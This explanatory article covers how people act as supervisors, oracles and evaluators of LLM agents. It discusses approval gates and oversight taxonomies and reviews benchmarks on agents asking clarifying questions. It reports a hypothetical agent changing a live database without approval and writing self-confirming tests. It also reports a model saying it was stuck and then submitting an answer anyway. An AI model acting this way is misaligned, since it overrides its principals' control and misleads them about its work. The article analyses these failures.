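# Human intervention in LLM agent systems: people as supervisors, oracles and evaluators

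## How agents work, and the three roles a person can take

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. An *LLM agent* is a program that uses such a model to carry out a task by calling tools, such as a web search, a file editor, a database or a payment service. It calls these tools in a loop and reads the result of each call before choosing the next action. Companies use agents for programming, customer service and research, and a single run can contain hundreds of actions.

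A person might tell an agent which of two accounts to use, refuse to let it delete a folder, or read the finished report and send it back. Engineers tend to call all such interventions "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three traditions. In aviation the person prevents harm, in the debate over autonomous weapons the person authorises a grave act, and in machine learning the person supplies training data. Someone well placed to do one of these jobs may be badly placed to do another, mostly because of what they can see at the time.

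### A run from start to finish

Take a small online shop whose developer asks a coding agent to add a refund feature. That is the whole request.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes any working agent as a combination of a model, a harness, an environment, and a user or institution that delegates the task. The harness is ordinary software around the model. It assembles the text that the model receives, lists the available tools, and carries out or refuses the actions the model proposes. The environment here is the shop's code and its databases. The model only proposes actions, each through a *tool call*, which names a tool and its inputs in a fixed format. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model gives a final answer or the run hits a limit on steps or cost.

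For the refund feature the run might go like this:

1. Search the code for "payment". Result: four files, one of which charges customers' cards.
2. Open that file. Result: the shop stores each order as a single charge.
3. Write a function that returns the whole charge to the customer's card. Result: file saved.
4. Write tests and run them. Result: one fails, because the database has nowhere to record a refund.
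5. Write a *migration*, a script that changes the structure of a database, and run it on a test copy. Result: a new column.
6. Run the tests again. Result: all pass.
7. Run the migration on the live database. Result: a new column there too.
8. Report that the feature is finished, with a list of the changed lines.

The run ends without an error message, but it raises two concerns. Nobody had said whether the shop gives partial refunds, so at step 3 the agent guessed. The tests from step 4 contain the same guess, so they pass whether or not it is right; Zhu and Cai note this as a general weakness of tests that an agent writes for its own work. At step 7, the agent also changed the shop's real order database without anybody looking.

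The ordered record of a run (the task, then each action and what came back) is its *trajectory*. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-Bench*, a set of test tasks for agents that work with people, write this down formally. At step *t* the environment is in some state *s*ₜ and there is a history *h*ₜ of everything so far. Each participant *i* observes

*o*ᵢᵗ = *O*ᵢ(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *G*),

where *G* is a graph of who takes part, who may contact whom, and with what permissions. The participant then picks an action from a personal set *A*ᵢ, the environment moves to its next state, and the trajectory collects the observations, actions and states. What is useful in this notation is that a person gets an *O* and an *A* just as an agent does. The developer may see only the changed lines at step 8, while the agent saw every file. The developer may also have an action, "approve", that the agent lacks.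 Much of what separates one human role from another comes down to those two symbols.

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same request can produce quite different trajectories, and researchers often run a task more than once. *pass@3* is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. In general, if a task has *n* recorded attempts of which *c* succeeded, the usual estimate of pass@k, which Wu and colleagues credit to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues, is

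1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) counts the ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, picked at random from the *n*, are all failures.

Suppose the agent gets the refund feature right half the time and its attempts are independent. Its pass@3 is then 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, while the chance that all three attempts succeed is only 12.5%. Zhu and Cai care more about this second kind of reliability, because a business needs an agent that works every time. A high pass@3 helps only if a person or a test can tell which attempt was good. Retrying is still a fair alternative to compare with any kind of human help, since it takes nobody's attention until it's time to choose an attempt.

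### Teams of agents, and stand-ins for people

A *multi-agent system* divides a task among several agents, often under an *orchestrator* that plans and assigns the parts. *Reasoning Capacity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pezeshkpour, Kandogan and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that moves data and instructions, a planner that splits the task and matches the pieces to agents, and the agents themselves. In the shop, an orchestrator might give the database to one agent, the payment service to another and the tests to a third. A person is still needed, because if the orchestrator wrongly tells every agent that refunds are always for the full amount, the testing agent will test for full refunds and miss the error. Zhu and Cai write that a critic working from the same misleading context as the agent it checks is not an external check.

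Human participants are slow and expensive, so many studies of human help use a *simulated user* instead, a language model that plays the person and usually has information the agent lacks. In HAS-Bench, GPT-4.1 plays this role by default. The agent gets special tools for asking a question, requesting a review and requesting authorisation. When it calls one, the run pauses while the software passes the request to the simulated user and adds the reply to the agent's memory. Wu and colleagues also give the simulated user a persona, with traits such as patience and cooperativeness, which shape its answers to questions, and risk tolerance, which affects what it will authorise.

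For the refund task, the simulated user's instructions might include the fact that the shop gives partial refunds, which the agent would learn only by asking. This setup is cheap and repeatable, and it isolates the value of one piece of information. It is much weaker evidence about people, because a simulated user is always available and doesn't tire of approving requests. Wu and colleagues had human reviewers check a sample of the scenarios for realism, but that check doesn't show whether the simulated user behaves like a person.

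### Supervisor, oracle, evaluator

The main things a person can do in a run differ in what the person sees, what they send back, who starts the exchange, and whether the agent must obey.

| | Supervisor | Oracle | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | A pending action, or the run as it unfolds | The agent's question and whatever context comes with it | An output, sometimes with the trajectory behind it |
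| What the person sends back | Approval, refusal, a stop, a new direction, or a takeover | A fact, a preference or expert knowledge | Acceptance or rejection, a score, comments, edits |
| Who starts | The harness at a preset point, the agent, or the person | Usually the agent, though the person can volunteer | Usually the person, once there is something to judge |
| Must the agent obey? | Yes | No; the answer is material for the agent's next choice | The verdict settles the fate of the work; comments matter only if another attempt follows |

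A *supervisor* has authority over the run. At step 7, the harness could hold the migration at an *approval gate*, a point where an action waits until a person or a substitute allows it. The developer would see the script and the name of the live database, and could approve, refuse, or make a backup and run the script personally. The developer could also have watched from the beginning and sent an *interruption*, which is a stop or a message sent while the agent is working.

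An *oracle* supplies information the agent cannot find out for itself. Before step 3, the agent could have sent a *clarification request* asking whether the shop gives partial refunds, and the developer could have answered that it does, within 30 days of delivery. The harness does not enforce the answer, so the agent can misread it, or apply it to the refund screen but not to the payment code.

An *evaluator* judges an output or a trajectory, either to decide whether to accept it or to improve later runs. At step 8 the developer reads the changed lines, tries to refund half an order, finds it impossible and rejects the work. The live database has already changed by then, so a correct verdict can come too late to prevent some of the damage.

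A model receives everything as text, so the word "stop" in the conversation is one more input that it may or may not act on. A person's refusal is binding when the harness enforces it by withholding the tool call or the password. Zhu and Cai write that if the agent does something irreversible before it asks, the exchange "is notification rather than control".

Of the four questions, who starts the exchange is the least reliable guide to the person's role. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use professional software, has two modes of human help. In one, an expert watches and takes over after seeing a serious error. In the other, the agent asks for help, as it would from an oracle, but the expert responds by carrying out the requested action in the software. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the orchestrator can also start the exchange, for instance when costs accumulate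 or behaviour looks unusual. Agents' questions go to the orchestrator too, which determines whether a human sees them.

Wu and colleagues offer a workable rule for sorting real messages by their effect rather than their wording. A message that determines whether, how or by whom an action runs is control. Otherwise, a message that judges or refines something that already exists is feedback. Any remaining message that supplies information for the task is clarification. "Don't run that migration" is control, "the refund screen is too cluttered" is feedback, and "the limit is 30 days" is clarification, though a developer might type all three in a single message.

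Like that developer, one person often holds all three roles, and may go through them within an hour. A larger company might split them, so that a product manager answers the agent's questions, an operations engineer protects the live database and a senior programmer reviews the result. Zhu and Cai also distinguish the person who delegates a task from the person who operates the controls, and both from the people whom the outcome affects. The shop's customers, for example, are affected by whether they get a refund but hold none of the three roles.

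### How much of the run an intervention addresses

The second dimension is *scope*. A person can address one reasoning step, a subtask, the whole plan, or the way a team of agents is organised. A person in any of the three roles can work at any of these levels, as the refund feature shows.

| Scope | Supervisor | Oracle | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Blocks the migration on the live database | Tells the agent that the code stores prices in cents | Marks the step where the agent assumed full refunds |
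| Subtask | Takes over the connection to the payment service | Explains how a partial refund changes the sales tax | Rejects the tests because none covers a partial refund |
| Plan | Holds the run until the plan has a backup before the migration | Mentions that refunds over a certain sum need a fraud check, which the plan lacks | Judges after the run that building the screen first wasted half the work |
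| Team organisation | Takes access to the live database away from all agents but one | Tells the orchestrator which agent has the accounting rules | Compares ten runs and finds that the separate testing agent catches nothing |

An intervention's scope is what it addresses, but its effects can spread further. "We give partial refunds" answers a question about a single step, but it may require a new database column, a new field on the screen and several tests. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) shows this spread by drawing a plan as a directed acyclic graph. Each node is a subtask for an agent, each arrow shows that one subtask needs another's output, and the arrows never form a loop. A person can comment on the whole plan or on part of it, and trace which later subtasks depend on that part.

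Pezeshkpour and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction in 2024. People can add agents or data to a system, do part of the task themselves, or give feedback on a single case, an agent or the planner. They expected hands-on work on single cases to take a great deal of effort and advice to the planner to take a manageable amount. Theirs was a position paper with no experiment to support the estimate, but the reasoning is simple, since a system carries out many steps under one plan.

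The errors a person can catch depend on the scope of what they review. Zhu and Cai point out that a person who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong value inside one tool call, and a person who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. The plan for the refund feature could include the step "update the database", which looks sensible but doesn't specify which database.

### Other ways to divide the field

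There is no standard way to classify human involvement. *Who Does What?* (2026) finds no common framework for describing the roles of language models in decision-making, and surveys of neighbouring fields also differ. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) separates intervention during a task from evaluation after it. Li, An and colleagues' *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) lists human intervention as one of four uses of language models, alongside task allocation, motion planning and action generation. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) covers when to involve a person, whom to involve, for what kind of exchange and through which channel. In Moghaddam and Alipour's *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, "intervention" refers instead to the AI stepping into the human's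 activity.

The closest published scheme to supervisor, oracle and evaluator is in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, a survey by Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025). It names three human contributions: providing information, giving feedback and taking control. These correspond roughly to the oracle, evaluator and supervisor, respectively. The survey was first posted in May 2025 and appeared in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue, in July 2026.

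They further divide feedback into four types. Evaluative feedback is a rating, a ranking or a yes or no. Corrective feedback is a direct edit. Guidance covers instructions, critiques and demonstrations. Implicit feedback is whatever the agent infers from a person's behaviour, such as clicks and purchases. A rating is easy to collect but gives the agent little idea of what to fix, while an edit gives it much more information but takes the person more effort. Feedback can apply to the whole output or a segment of it, and can come before, during or after the task.

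The match with the three roles is loose in several places. Feedback in this broad sense includes demonstrations before the run and corrections during it, so it covers more than judging what an agent has produced. Implicit feedback hardly fits any role, since a customer who clicks "refund" may not know that an agent is learning from it. Zou and colleagues also count constraints as information, although "never refund more than the customer paid" is as much an order as a fact. They list supervision as one of four forms of collaboration, alongside delegation, cooperation and coordination, but their supervisor evaluates the agent's work in real time as well as correcting it.

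Researchers differ on how to classify a person's help with logging in. Suppose the agent needs the developer's login for the payment service. Zou and colleagues list login credentials under information. Wu and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the survey, class a request that the human log in as control, because the human then performs an action in the agent's place. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats supplying credentials as part of an approver's work, along with signing off on consequential actions. All three choices are defensible, because a password gives the agent both information and the ability to act.

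Researchers disagree more deeply about what counts as oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises a taxonomy from Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which classifies people by their causal role in a process. A person *in* the loop is constitutive, because the process produces no output without their contribution. A person *on* the loop is corrective, because they stand outside the normal causal chain but can prevent or override its output. By that definition, a compulsory approval gate seems constitutive and an interruption seems corrective, so a supervisor can act in either role. Baum and Laux treat oversight proper as corrective. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by contrast, includes approval checkpoints in human oversight, along with monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. The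 difference matters in practice because a run that requires approval stops when the supervisor is absent, while a run that is only monitored continues.

Other schemes measure how much a person is involved without specifying the kind of involvement. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation, and mentions the levels of driving automation as a later example. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels from four kinds of authority.

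Feng and colleagues also have five levels, which they name after the user's role. With the user as *operator*, the developer writes the refund feature and the agent helps on request. As *collaborator*, the developer shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any time. As *consultant*, the developer comments and states preferences while the agent leads, and may be unable to edit the output directly. The *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs a signature, and the *observer* can read logs and press an emergency off-switch. They keep the model and tools the same throughout their own example to argue that an agent's developers choose its autonomy, which does not follow automatically from its ability. The user can also be another AI agent. The scheme has no separate level for someone who judges the work afterwards, which a user in any of the five roles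 might do. The term "consultant" can confuse readers because *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets the scheme beside an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues in which the consultant is the AI.

Zou and colleagues add the Human Agency Scale to their survey because their other categories don't address how far people should be involved in a task. The scale comes from *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues that examined workers' preferences and the technology's abilities across occupational tasks. Its five levels are A1 (full automation), A2 (minimal human input), A3 (equal partnership), A4 (agent-assisted work) and A5 (the task depends on continuous human involvement).

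Wu and colleagues turned these levels into experimental settings. At A1 the agent has no tools for contacting a person. At A3 it can ask for clarification, feedback or authorisation, and the simulated user mostly waits for a request. A4 is defined as a human-led process with substantial human input, but in the experiment that compares the levels it adds only one volunteered message, with predefined content, at a fixed turn. An A4 score therefore measures the effect of one well-informed message and provides little evidence about what happens when a person leads the work.

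## Answering the agent's questions: the person as oracle

In the refund run, the agent guessed at step 3 that the shop gives only full refunds. One question to the developer would have prevented the mistake. For such a question to help, the agent has to notice that something is missing, realise it can't find the answer on its own, and word a question the developer can answer. Then the developer has to reply, and the agent has to use the reply everywhere it matters.

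### Where the exchange can break down

Many gaps in a request become apparent only after the agent starts work. An agent told to "add a refund feature", for example, may not notice until it reads the payment code that nothing there covers refunding half an order. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) hid facts from database tasks and counted how many of the gaps Claude Opus 4.6 asked about. The model asked about roughly 61% of them when it could explore the database, but only about 11% when it had just the written task. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most of what it needs to know, although asking later also has drawbacks.

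When the agent finds a gap, it has to judge whether it can fill the gap without asking. The shop's code shows whether it stores prices in cents, so a question about that would waste the developer's time. The refund policy isn't in the code, so the agent has to ask. In experiments, the more common mistake is to guess instead of asking. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave coding agents shortened versions of bug reports from real software projects, and the models went ahead without asking unless the prompt told them to ask. Even with encouragement, only two of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4 (89% accuracy) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (84%), could reliably tell a shortened report from a complete one.

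Even when an agent asks about the right missing information, the user may be unable to answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 incomplete bug reports, then had GPT-5 check whether the complete reports contained the answers. The answerable questions tended to be about things a user can see, such as which web address appears in an error message, while the unanswerable ones were about the program's internals, such as which error-handling logic had failed. The complete report only approximates what a user knows, since a real user may know more or less than it contains.

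Follow-up questions can recover information that an agent's first question missed. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven coding agents on 2,250 programming problems that lacked a goal or a technical requirement, or used a vague term. GPT5-Coder identified 66% of the missing technical requirements in its opening reply and had recovered 95% by the end of a scripted conversation. It averaged about 1.5 turns per recovered requirement, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Agents' skill at the opening question correlated only weakly (0.32) with their skill over a whole conversation.

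Agents can receive a good answer and fail to use it. In Ambig-SWE, a simulated user could tell the agent which files needed changing. Qwen 3 Coder often received this information and then searched the code for the same files anyway. It solved 52% of the issues where it had been given the locations and 55% of those where it had not. The two groups contain different issues, so the three-point difference may mean little, but the trajectories show the wasted steps. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in 341 tasks where a model had to turn a vague request for a game, app or website into a written list of requirements. The models that asked the most effective questions did not necessarily write the best requirements.

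### HiL-Bench and the Ask-F1 score

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations for AI models, released HiL-Bench in April 2026. Half of its 300 tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent has to fix or extend real software. The other half come from BIRD, where it has to answer a question by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The researchers chose tasks on which top models reach a pass@3 of about 85% with full information. Annotators then hid or muddled some of that information to create 1,131 *blockers*, three to five in each task, of three types:

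- **Missing information (42%).** One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" but gives no time limit for "quick".
- **Ambiguous requests (36%).** Another asks about "countries in the Middle East", and people draw that region differently.
- **Contradictory information (22%).** A third asks for statistics on schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

Annotators could not use a gap that an experienced programmer would fill by habit, such as how many times to retry a failed connection. The answer also had to be missing from everything the agent could read.

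To get an answer, the agent calls a tool named ask_human. The tool uses a fixed version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, to compare the agent's question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The model's judgments had 97% precision and 91% recall against human labels.

Each model runs every task in three conditions: with the blockers and no way to ask, with the blockers and access to ask_human, and with all the answers supplied at the start. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model solved it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

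A benchmark that rewarded only finding blockers would favour an agent that asks about everything, so the researchers also count wasted questions:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent working on a task with five blockers might ask 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Its recall would be 4/5, or 80%, and its precision 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 would be 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with five questions would score 80%.

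The results for the four models in the main experiment were as follows. The first two columns of figures are pass@3.

| Task type and model | Full information | Must decide to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| SQL: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| SQL: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
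| SQL: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The drops are so large partly because the benchmark requires an agent to resolve every blocker to pass, so small failures multiply. If an agent finds each blocker with probability *r*, independently of the others, it finds all the blockers in a four-blocker task with probability *r*⁴. Claude's recall of 61.2% on SQL then gives a 14% chance of success in one attempt and about a 36% chance of at least one success in three, close to the actual 39.3%. The same calculation gives about 32% for Gemini, which actually passed 35.3%. For GPT-5.4 it predicts under 1%, but the model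 passed 17.3%, so it probably found all the blockers in some tasks and few in others.

By this arithmetic, even an agent that found 90% of blockers would fail about a third of its single attempts. Partial success counts for more in ordinary work, where a refund feature with three of its four rules right is usually closer to finished than one with none. HiL-Bench also excludes tasks that models could pass by guessing. It is therefore useful for comparing how well agents ask questions, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how much a typical vague request harms an agent's work.

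The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per SQL task and otherwise relied on its own assumptions. Gemini asked 6.6 per task, but nearly two thirds of them were off target. The most striking claim is that in 45% of its "alignment" failures (runs that pursued the wrong goal or made something up), Claude wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. That is nine of 20 SQL runs, all with no way to ask a person. With ask_human available, it was eight of 20, which is more worrying but still a very small sample.

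The best newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 led in early December 2026 with 79.7, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3 and Grok 4.7 at 76.0. These scores can't be compared directly with the table above, because the leaderboard doesn't label its metric and lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 38.3, while the paper reports a combined pass@3 of 24% for that model. On the leaderboard itself, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored about twice as high as Opus 4.6. Some newer releases scored lower than their predecessors, although the margins of error overlap in both of these cases. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3, below Opus 4.7's 41.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3, below GPT-5.5's 39.7.

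### How much the answers recover

Ambig-SWE gives a better idea of how much answers help on tasks that an agent might solve without them. It uses 500 issues from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests with tests that check the fix. In the *Full* setting, the agent gets the original issue. In the *Hidden* setting, it gets a GPT-4o summary that omits much of the detail, and it can't ask questions. In the *Interaction* setting, it gets the summary and must question a simulated user, also GPT-4o. The simulated user has the original issue and, if the answer isn't in it, says it doesn't know.

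All six models solved significantly more issues with Interaction than with Hidden, by up to 74% in relative terms, but fewer than with Full. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with Full, the older Claude models up to about 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Part of each percentage comes from issues the model would solve without asking questions. In the Hidden setting, Claude Sonnet 4 partly made up for the missing text by exploring the code widely and trying several solutions. Its average run grew from 65 steps to 75 when it asked questions.

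Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared the summaries with issues that people had written badly, and found that the real issues contained more code snippets, error messages and file references. An agent working from a real vague report therefore probably has more information to start with and less to gain from asking questions.

The prompt in that experiment required the agent to ask, so the result doesn't show what happens when the agent must decide whether to ask. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) also removed information from SWE-Bench Verified tasks, but had one agent look for missing information while another wrote the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent doing both jobs. The pair came much closer than the single agent to the performance of an agent with complete instructions, and it asked less on simple tasks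 than on complicated ones.

### Ways of deciding when to ask

The simplest method is to tell the model in its prompt that it may ask questions. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with four models on 419 short programming tasks with missing requirements and 80 complete ones, allowing up to five questions per task. GPT-5.5 asked few questions, and 59% of them matched one of the benchmark's known gaps (precision), but they covered only 15% of those gaps (recall). Adding a checking agent in the style of Ask-or-Assume raised average recall across the four models from 19% to 24% but lowered precision from 42% to 33%. The advantage that Edwards and Schuster measured on large software projects therefore mostly disappears on small problems.

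Another approach has the agent state its confidence at each step and ask a person for help when it falls below a threshold. This works only if the agent is less confident when it will fail than when it will succeed. Good *calibration* doesn't guarantee this, because an agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks need a person. In Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but their ability to tell which tasks they can solve has not improved consistently.

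*Conformal prediction* is a principled way to set the threshold. The best-known example is KnowNo, a 2023 method by Ren and colleagues for robots that take spoken instructions. The language model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability. The researchers first collect example situations with known correct actions and find the probability level that the correct action reaches in, say, 90% of them (with a small adjustment for the number of examples). In a new situation, the robot keeps every option at or above that level. If only one option remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

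Suppose the threshold is 0.2, and the options for "put the bowl in the microwave" are the plastic bowl at 0.55, the metal bowl at 0.35 and the plate at 0.10. Both bowls are above the threshold, so the robot asks the person which one to use. The options above the threshold are guaranteed to include the correct action at least 90% of the time on average, provided that new situations resemble the examples used to set the threshold. The guarantee also requires access to the model's probabilities and a short list of options that includes the right one. A coding agent has no such list and often can't access the probabilities. If it generates a list that omits the correct reading of "refund", the threshold can't correct the omission.

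Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that low confidence can have different causes. An agent buying a shirt may be unsure because two hundred similar shirts are on sale, or because the customer never gave a size. In the first case it should choose carefully, and in the second it should ask. The method therefore requires the agent to give two numbers at each step, its confidence in its action and its estimate, from 0 to 1, of how incomplete the request is. If this estimate reaches a set threshold, the software replaces the agent's chosen action with a request for clarification.

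In tests with five models, half of the tasks had missing details. On simulated household tasks, the average F1 score for asking was 73% higher than with a single confidence number, and 36% higher than with a version that remembered its past confidence. The score only measures whether the agent asked at some point in an incomplete task, so a useless question counts as much as a good one. Matsnev used prompts because the alternatives need things that users of commercial models often lack or can't afford, such as token probabilities, many repeated runs per step, or labelled data for training. As a result, his method relies on models' own estimates, which tend to be overconfident.

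### Asking what would change the result

All of these methods look for signs that something is unclear, but many unclear details don't matter. For example, the developer never said what colour the refund button should be, and may not care.

ClarifyGPT, an earlier method, has a model write several programs from the same request and asks a question when they behave differently. This finds many gaps but also raises false alarms, because two programs can differ simply because one has a bug. Fang and colleagues' CONTRA starts from possible questions and discards those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes two plausible answers, has the model write three programs for each answer, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for that answer agree on it. CONTRA keeps the question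 if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input. For a question about refunds, the answers "full only" and "partial allowed" would give different results for a customer returning one of two items. After each reply, CONTRA checks which of the remaining questions still need asking.

| Method (average of four models) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
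| Ask-or-Assume | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA does best on all three measures but still misses more than 60% of the gaps. The behaviour test raises GPT-5-mini's precision from 28% to 36% but lowers its recall from 39% to 35%. Running six programs per candidate question is practical for a short function, but much less so for a change to a large online shop.

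Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, put an exact value on each answer. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and scheduling crews, in which a person knows facts that the records lack. Each plan *x* has a loss ℓ. The loss is 1 if nobody can carry out the plan, and otherwise the fraction by which the plan is worse than the best one, up to 1. The cost of not knowing a fact is its *regret*:

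Δ = min over *x* of max( ℓ(*x*, problem without the fact), ℓ(*x*, problem with the fact) )

The agent picks the plan whose worse case is least bad, and the regret is how bad that case is. If one plan is best in both cases, the regret is zero and the agent gains nothing by asking.

In one task, two vehicles take passengers from door to door. The fact that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for an agent that already knows all the other hidden facts. The limit of 25 minutes per ride has a regret of zero for the first agent and 0.141 for the second. The value of a question therefore changes as the answers come in, which is a good reason not to fix the list of questions in advance.

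Tang and colleagues paired many of the important facts with similar-sounding ones that leave the best plan unchanged, such as a return time for vehicle 2. They tested four recent models with a simulated operator. The three that asked questions regularly learned only a slightly larger share of the important facts than of the unimportant ones. On the larger of the main groups of tasks, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task in that group and learned 37% of the important facts. Across all 43 tasks, the share of first plans that were impossible to carry out ranged from 58% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 98% for GLM-5.3 Flash, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts from the start.

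This is surprising given the HiL-Bench ranking, where GPT-6.1 Sol scores 62.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash 56.3. In Ask2Decide, GLM-5.3 Flash asked 0.6 questions per task. A likely explanation is that many HiL-Bench blockers are visible, such as an undefined term or two rules that clash, while Ask2Decide's records often look complete but are out of date. For example, a record may list a vehicle's return time as 11:40, with nothing to suggest that today the vehicle returns at 10:00. Recent models seem to have become better at noticing visible problems, but they remain poor at suspecting information that looks fine.

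### Training agents to ask

Prompts rely on a model's existing tendencies, which training can change. *Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on examples of the desired behaviour. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) describes ClarifyCoder, a model fine-tuned to recognise incomplete programming problems. It responded with questions 64% of the time, and its rate of good questions was 52%, more than double that of the baseline models. All the test problems needed clarification, so the results don't show whether ClarifyCoder can also avoid needless questions about clear requests.

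In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries things out and a numerical reward strengthens the behaviour that scores well, so what it learns depends on what the reward measures. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* rewards questions that narrow down what the user wants. The method is named after information gain, a standard measure of how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. If four refund policies are equally likely, a yes-or-no question that rules out two of them gains one bit of information. But that question is still useless if all four policies would lead to the same code.

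Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig trained a small model, CLARITI (8 billion parameters), to ask users for missing information that would help a coding agent. To measure what helps, they removed different kinds of information from bug reports and estimated how much each kind contributed to an agent's success. Error messages and similar details had the highest estimated contribution, ahead of guidance on how to write the fix and descriptions of the expected behaviour, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. They then rewarded the model for questions that were both important by this measure and answerable by a user. A coding agent given the answers to CLARITI's questions solved 36.8% of incomplete issues, the same as with GPT-5's questions, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per issue and GPT-5 asked 5.1. CLARITI asks all its questions before work begins, so it can't help with gaps that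 turn up later.

HiL-Bench's training experiment let the agent ask questions during the run. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of +0.3 for each question that hit a new blocker and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, they added the share of blockers found to the reward. An agent that found three of four blockers with five questions would earn 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75, or 1.45. The agent with 50 questions from the earlier example would earn 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8, or −2.6, and one that never asked would earn zero.

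These numbers reflect a judgement about the value of a person's time. In a task with four blockers, a hit adds 0.3 plus a quarter of a point at the end, and a miss subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected total whenever the chance of a hit is above roughly 15%. A company whose oracle is an expensive specialist, or one person answering many agents, would want a much larger penalty for a miss.

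The company's blog post on *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on SQL tasks and 17 on software tasks, and that more tasks passed. A model trained on only one domain also improved on the other. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty that it can't resolve alone. They may be right, but the evidence is thin, because each test set had 30 tasks and both domains shared the ask_human tool and the same rules for writing blockers. Every training task also contained at least three blockers, so the model could have simply learned that there is always something to ask about.

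### How real people answer

The oracle in most of these experiments replies at once, has the answer and is never wrong. But it can be less helpful than a person. HiL-Bench's tool returns "irrelevant question" when an agent asks a broad question, and if one question covers two blockers, it gives the answer for only one of them. A colleague would probably answer for both and mention something else the agent hadn't asked about.

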